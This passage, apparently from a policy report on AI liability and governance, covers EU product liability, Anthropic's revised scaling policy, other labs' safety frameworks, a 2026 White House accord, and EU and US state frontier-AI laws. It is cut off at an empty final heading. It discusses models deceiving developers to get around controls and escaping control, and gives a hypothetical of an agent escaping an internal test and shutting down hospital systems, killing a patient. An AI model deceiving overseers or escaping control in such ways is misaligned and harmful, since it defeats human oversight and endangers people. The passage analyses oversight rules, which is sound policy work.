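The clinic did not make the software, so the patient would still have to prove the clinic was negligent to recover damages from it. If the clinic had built the software for its own use, it could be liable as the manufacturer.

If both the software company and the developer are liable, the patient can collect the whole sum from either. The companies can then divide the cost, and the developer can still rely on its indemnity. But if the software company doesn't have €2 million, the developer bears the shortfall. Without the Directive, the loss would usually have stayed with the clinic, or with the patient if the clinic couldn't pay. The Directive therefore gives developers a reason to find out which small companies use their models in medicine and whether those companies are insured.

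Software already on the market stays under the old rules, but a substantial update can bring it under the new ones. Since developers replace their models every few months, many products may come under the Directive fairly soon.

### Who is best able to prevent the harm?

The committee's principle resembles the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose the developer could spend €500,000 to stop its model confusing "weekly" with "daily", while 1,000 software companies would each have to spend €5,000 to work around the fault. The developer's fix would cost a tenth as much. But only a company with access to the prescription can check the instruction against it, and that check may cost very little. So the party best able to prevent harm can differ between faults in the same product.

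Developers see test results and patterns of failure that deployers do not, and they can often fix a hosted model for every customer. They also tend to have much more money than deployers. The advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, argues on economic grounds that liability should fall primarily on developers.

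The deployer knows what it is using the model for and chooses whether to add a filter, have a person check the output, or keep the model out of a dangerous task. If the developer had to pay for every accident, a clinic that deploys the model would have less reason to check its instructions, and the developer might ban medical uses that help patients.

Ludlam and colleagues argue that businesses must stay responsible for how they use AI, partly because accepting a supplier's terms implies that they understand the risks. That reason is weak, because a small company that clicks "accept" on standard terms learns nothing about how often the model confuses doses. The claim that businesses must stay responsible is much stronger, and *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) takes it further. It argues that the law does not have to accommodate companies that cannot profitably run AI doctors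 or lawyers while taking responsibility for what these systems say.

The UK taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm further down the chain that they could not have foreseen. This is fair when the accident is very unusual, but special rules for medical uses and OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm suggest that developers foresaw those dangers. A developer can still argue that the injury would not have happened if its customer had followed the rules.

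The committee's argument is strongest for faults that only the developer could have found. When a deployer had the information and a cheap way to prevent the injury, it should bear much of the cost, even if the developer is richer. Courts may struggle to tell these cases apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that harm is hard to trace to a specific design choice, especially because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

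### Five layers of human choice

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, suggests a method for deciding who is to blame. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, published by The Brighter Side of News, describes the five layers at which he looks for human decisions.

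In the methotrexate case, the first two layers belong mostly to the developer, which set the model's objective and chose its training data and feedback. The third is deployment, where the software company decided to use the model for drug instructions and the clinic decided to trust them. The fourth is the nurse's request. The fifth is care after launch, where a lawyer would ask whether anyone had seen similar mistakes and how they responded.

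At each layer Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. A company could not end the inquiry by saying that nobody told the model to write "once a day". But the companies will fight hardest over that division, and Hilbert relies on courts to settle it under existing law. He does not claim that his method produces exact percentages.

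*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper with a very similar argument, calls AI outputs "a composite of layered human intents". This stretches the word "intent", because everyone in the example intended the patient to get correct instructions. The better reason to hold any of them responsible is that they could have foreseen the error and prevented it.

Hilbert also identifies four gaps in existing institutions. Several companies may jointly cause one injury, claimants can't see inside the systems, later changes can remove safeguards, and lawsuits take years while the software keeps running. For the first gap, he points to the American Superfund law on hazardous waste, under which one polluter may have to pay for a whole clean-up if the harm can't be divided among the polluters. For the second, he would presume that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs,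 unless it shows that it took adequate care. The Directive already has somewhat similar rules for injuries, but it does little to speed up lawsuits.

### Open-weight models

Suppose the software company had downloaded an open-weight model, trained it further on medical notes and run it on its own server. The developer would receive no fees, so a cap based on fees would be zero. It would also have no control over the copy and might not know that the clinic exists.

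This is a good reason to make the software company responsible for what it changed. Under the Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as the maker of the modified version. The original developer has a strong defence if the further training introduced the dosing error, but a much weaker one if the error was there from the start.

The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a small model online should be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away its weights to attract customers to its other services, and some open-weight licences may be too restrictive to count as open source. Either way, a business that builds a free model into a commercial product can be liable for that product, so the patient in Dublin could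 still sue the software company.

It is harder to decide who should pay when someone removes a model's safeguards and uses it to injure strangers. That person is clearly to blame but may be anonymous or have no money. The developer did not choose the crime, but it knew others could remove the safeguards. A court would therefore need to consider what the developer knew when it published the weights, how dangerous the model was without safeguards, and how much the release added to what criminals could already get elsewhere.

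*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a company releases a system when deciding who is responsible for its harms. Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, resembles a Pomeranian because it has an owner who is responsible for it. A low-risk open model that thousands of people have copied is more like a fox, which people tolerated although nobody owned it.

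Nobody can get rid of a dangerous model once people have copied its weights. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), wants stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be undone and notes that Chinese developers are publishing more and more open-weight models. A British victim could find it very hard to collect damages from a Chinese developer, so for the most dangerous models a safeguard before release is worth much more than a right to sue afterwards.

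## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what became of it

Developers choose most of the safeguards they apply before a release, and the largest ones publish their rules in safety frameworks like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

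### How a safety framework works

A safety framework combines a capability threshold, a test and a safeguard. The threshold is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping an amateur produce a biological weapon. The test checks whether the model has that ability. If it does, the company must have the safeguard in place before going any further.

In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

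Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights. It could release the model only if leading experts, after dozens of hours on each dangerous topic, failed to get seriously harmful help from it.

A model can cross a danger threshold between two tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It planned to test each time "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set each test so that a model would start failing at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. Suppose, in invented units, that the threshold is at 600 and models start failing the test at 100. A model that passes the test at 99 is next tested at 396, where it fails but is still well short of 600.

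If a model failed and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, the company would not resume training until the safeguards for storing the model were in place.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

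Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy had one narrow exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe.

Anthropic widened that exception in October 2024. As Williams and Freund point out, it could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then have to press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and in May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get the impression of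 a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

The policy did change the company's work. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and replies, largely because the policy required models to resist attempts to get around their safeguards. The effort also required work from many teams that had other priorities. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons.

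In a review of the first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated level 3, Anthropic also narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it look as though the company was adjusting the standard to fit the security it had.

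### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Help for amateurs with chemical and biological weapons | Level 3 safeguards | Level 3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
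| Theft of weights by state hackers | Protection expected at higher levels, which Anthropic never fully defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Requirements tied to the next levels | A published Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Public reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months |

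In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports cover public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, approval must come from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to represent the public interest. Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a report covered an extremely capable model and left out important information. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

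Anthropic will still delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also wait if every rival with such a model can already make that argument and Anthropic cannot.

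Neither situation covers a close race against one careless rival, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The promise about a comfortable lead also lapses once Anthropic thinks it has lost that lead. If it were four months ahead and needed nine months to finish a safeguard, it could resume after about four months with the safeguard unfinished.

Anthropic can pause without having promised to, as it made explicit in April. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July (version 3.4), states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, though neither of the two situations obviously required it to.

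### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A laboratory study could give better evidence, but more powerful models were already available by the time one finished.

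The same thing happened with AI research. A model would cross one threshold in the old policy if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company would then have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with the much higher one about doubling the pace of progress.

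The safeguards for the higher levels were also very hard to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Karnofsky said the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He thought Anthropic could meet the security requirements in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

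Anthropic had hoped governments would be helping by then, but it wrote that politicians had instead turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism.

### Would a pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy.

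Whether this is right depends on how rivals react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's next model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries a 3% risk. If Anthropic pauses, it removes its own 1%. The pause then increases the total risk only if it pushes the rival's above about 4%, perhaps because Anthropic's customers and researchers move there and help it go faster. A rival that is already moving as fast as it can may not be able to speed up much. Anthropic would also count the safety research lost during the pause as a reason against pausing. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic, which is making the estimates, earns billions of dollars if it decides not to pause.

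The critics' best reply is that a promise that lapses when rivals press ahead fails just when people need it. The pressure to skip a safeguard comes mostly from rivals, as in the race model, and a company with no competitors can be careful without promising anything. Anthropic seemed to accept this reasoning in 2023, when it declined to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

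Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a believable alarm because Anthropic would have given up so much by pausing. If the company instead publicly reports that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway, far fewer people will notice. Karnofsky doubts that a pause would work as an alarm while the evidence is still ambiguous, and thinks most people would see it as a false alarm. He accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic committed to one in advance.

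He also thinks that strict promises distort a company's judgement. Staff may follow the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable and forget its purpose. If crossing a threshold triggers a ruinously expensive safeguard, the company has a strong reason to decide that its model has not crossed it. This is a serious problem with the old policy, but it is at least as good an argument for letting outsiders decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

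Williams and Freund were unhappy with the new policy at first but later came to approve of it, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They had never thought a pause very likely. Their conclusion seems right about the new text, and Anthropic did keep the safeguards it already had. But the company benefited from the old promise for more than two years. According to Amodei, some people choose to work at Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Anyone who joined because of the promise to pause was relying on a much weaker commitment than it appeared to be.

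Karnofsky objects to treating every revision as dishonourable, because companies will stop experimenting with safety policies if they can never correct a mistake. If he had known in 2023 that people would read the policy as permanent, he would have proposed a far less ambitious one, which would have been a better start. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, and few outsiders would have guessed otherwise from Anthropic's own summaries.

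If the real obstacle is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should push hard for rules that bind everyone, as Williams and Freund argued in March. Amodei's November essay did much of this.

### The clauses at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI added its own exception when it revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

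This closely resembles the footnote Anthropic had added six months earlier. Both companies started from a high standard and reserved the right to lower it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful of OpenAI's conditions, because outsiders would at least know what had happened. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival is weaker than it sounds, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet it. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's lower standard to justify lowering its own.

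Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This warning sets no conditions for backing out, so it leaves Google much more freedom than OpenAI's clause leaves OpenAI. A September 2025 revision added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some uses inside the company.

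Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is stricter in one respect. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level, and would not release one at the "high" level until it had reduced the risk. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique, a kind of argument that Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out.

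### Checking whether companies keep their promises

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven developers made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and report their models' limitations. Nine more companies joined later. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined how well all 16 had kept their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

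The researchers broke each commitment into specific actions and searched for public evidence that the company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that never described it would score the same as one with none. Companies also have a decent reason to withhold details of their defences, since these could help an attacker. The method can also overrate a company. OpenAI's top score is consistent with the GPT-4o case, because a company can publish thorough test results after giving its testers only a week. The low average is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises, though a promise that nobody can check is of little use to the public.

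The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on eight companies across 35 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including its safety framework and how it handles current harms. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for preparing for the possibility that AI escapes human control.

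These grades involve much more judgement than the White House study did. The institute chose the indicators and the panel, and it has clear views on what companies should do, having organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause. Some companies did not answer the questionnaire, so the panel had less evidence about them. The ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades, because the experts could see the same kinds of evidence for each company, whereas the gap between a C and a B depends on how strictly they graded.

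Both exercises also came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A grader can reward a company for having a framework, but can't observe whether the company will still follow it when doing so becomes very expensive.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

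The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls would monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
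- An internal team would make sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company acts on the findings.

The accord is broader than Anthropic's framework in that it commits six competitors to the same structure. An outside auditor who reports to the board could also catch problems that a company's own staff miss or play down. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step".

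But the accord contains no capability thresholds, and the signatories did not agree to delay a model if the auditor finds a serious fault. "Remediated" could mean fixed before release or months later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they have those standards, one company's auditor could check for much less than another's.

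The accord also creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump had ordered a different voluntary scheme in June, under which the government would examine frontier models before release. The law firm sees the accord as a move away from that approach. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days.

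So far, the signatories have mainly agreed to deadlines. Officials met the six companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would set up the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then. The White House announced no penalty for missing these deadlines.

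## Laws that put duties on developers: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties, with fines for violations. The state laws mostly require developers to report accidents and describe how they handle catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act also requires the developers of the most powerful models to reduce those risks.

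### The AI Act's duties for every model

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

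The European Commission's *Article 53* lists what every developer of a general-purpose model must do:

- keep documents on how it trained and tested the model, and give them to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

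The second duty could have helped the software company in the methotrexate example. If the developer's tests had shown that the model confuses "weekly" with "daily", the company would have had a good argument that the documents should mention it. Developers who release open-weight models under a free licence don't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

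### Extra duties for the most powerful models

Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market or the public at large. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (1 followed by 25 zeros). A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

A common rule of thumb for the total is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 30 times the EU's threshold.

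A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in the group, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it the way a hostile user would. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware from theft and tampering.

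These duties are only a few lines long, so the EU had independent experts write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which explains how to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its chapter on safety and security. A developer that follows this chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer also decides in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level.

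The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A developer has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health or property. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

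Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek was not on the list either. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

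The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, so the first year is likely to bring more requests for information than fines.

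### Three similar state laws

California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

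New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, including the definitions. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

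A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover capability thresholds and safeguards, and explain how the company uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses internally. The company sends the state a confidential summary of those risks, normally every three months.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it does so in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

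In these laws, "catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

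- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The most important change from the voluntary system is that a state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can still rewrite that framework. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and the law only required companies to publish any material change to their frameworks, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

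### Where the states differ

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that in Illinois the 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's law uses similar wording. A company therefore cannot delay its report until an internal investigation has removed all doubt.

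Only Illinois requires audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work.

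California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but New York's act has no such section. Both states also require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's channel as an improvement on California's law. Under California's SB 53, once an employee has shown that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway, so California's protection looks at least as strong as Illinois's.

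New York set up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run its system. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets that office add reporting rules without going back to the legislature, which could matter a lot in a field that changes this quickly. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of running each state's system.

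| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
| Model size | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or Commission decision | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
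| Published documents | Summary of training content; the main safety report goes to the AI Office | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and redacted audit |
| Incident report | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer describes its own use of them | Developer describes its own use of them | Yearly independent audit |
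| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law applies | Protected | No provision | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

In all three states, the main penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must still report a critical safety incident, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so a victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product law, which the statutes leave intact.

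### What California may add

California has since passed two laws on auditing AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both. The laws could make audits more trustworthy, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to be audited.

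On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would change this. The state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also need a tested way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The most radical proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. A cap is hard to define because developers already use models to write code and run experiments. Capping all such work would be very costly, but if the cap covered only research without human input, developers might easily avoid it by having an engineer approve each step.

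Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

### A serious incident on a Monday

Suppose a developer had revenue of $2 billion last year and trained its main model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It sells the model in the EU and all three states, and it has signed the Code of Practice. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that an agent has escaped from an internal test and shut down the computers of a company that runs hospitals in New York and Dublin. A patient has died because a monitor failed, and others are still in danger.

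The developer lost control of a frontier model and somebody died, so this is a critical safety incident in every state. Its deadlines are:

- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.:** a suitable authority, such as the police, because patients are in imminent danger.
- **Wednesday 3 March:** the EU's AI Office, if the disruption to the hospitals is serious and irreversible. Otherwise the Code allows until Saturday for a serious cybersecurity breach.
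- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.:** New York's new office, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- **Tuesday 16 March:** California's Office of Emergency Services.

The company's lawyers would probably write one account and send it to everyone it has to notify by Wednesday. None of these four laws makes the developer tell the victim, the hospital company, what happened, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may do so. The public would not see the state reports, because all three state laws exempt them from freedom of information requests. The states will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

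If the developer told none of the three states, it could owe $1 million in each, for a total of $3 million, or 0.15% of its annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine is the larger of €15 million and 3% of annual revenue, which is $60 million for a developer with revenue of $2 billion. Missing a deadline in the Code would not automatically bring a fine, because the law requires reporting without undue delay, but never reporting would be very hard to defend.

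Suppose the developer had also broken its framework's rule on isolating agents, and then published a misleading statement about the danger. If each court counted every failure separately and applied the higher rate to later ones, the maximum would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. In Illinois it would be $4 million, because the duty to follow a framework doesn't begin there until 2028. The $14 million total would still be only 0.7% of annual revenue.

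The states' duty to report also depends heavily on whether anyone is injured. If the agent had shut down a bank and caused $200 million in damage without injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it to any of the three states, unless the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes. The developer would probably still have to tell the AI Office. The July attack on Hugging Face was more like the bank case than the hospital case.

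### Are the duties strong enough?

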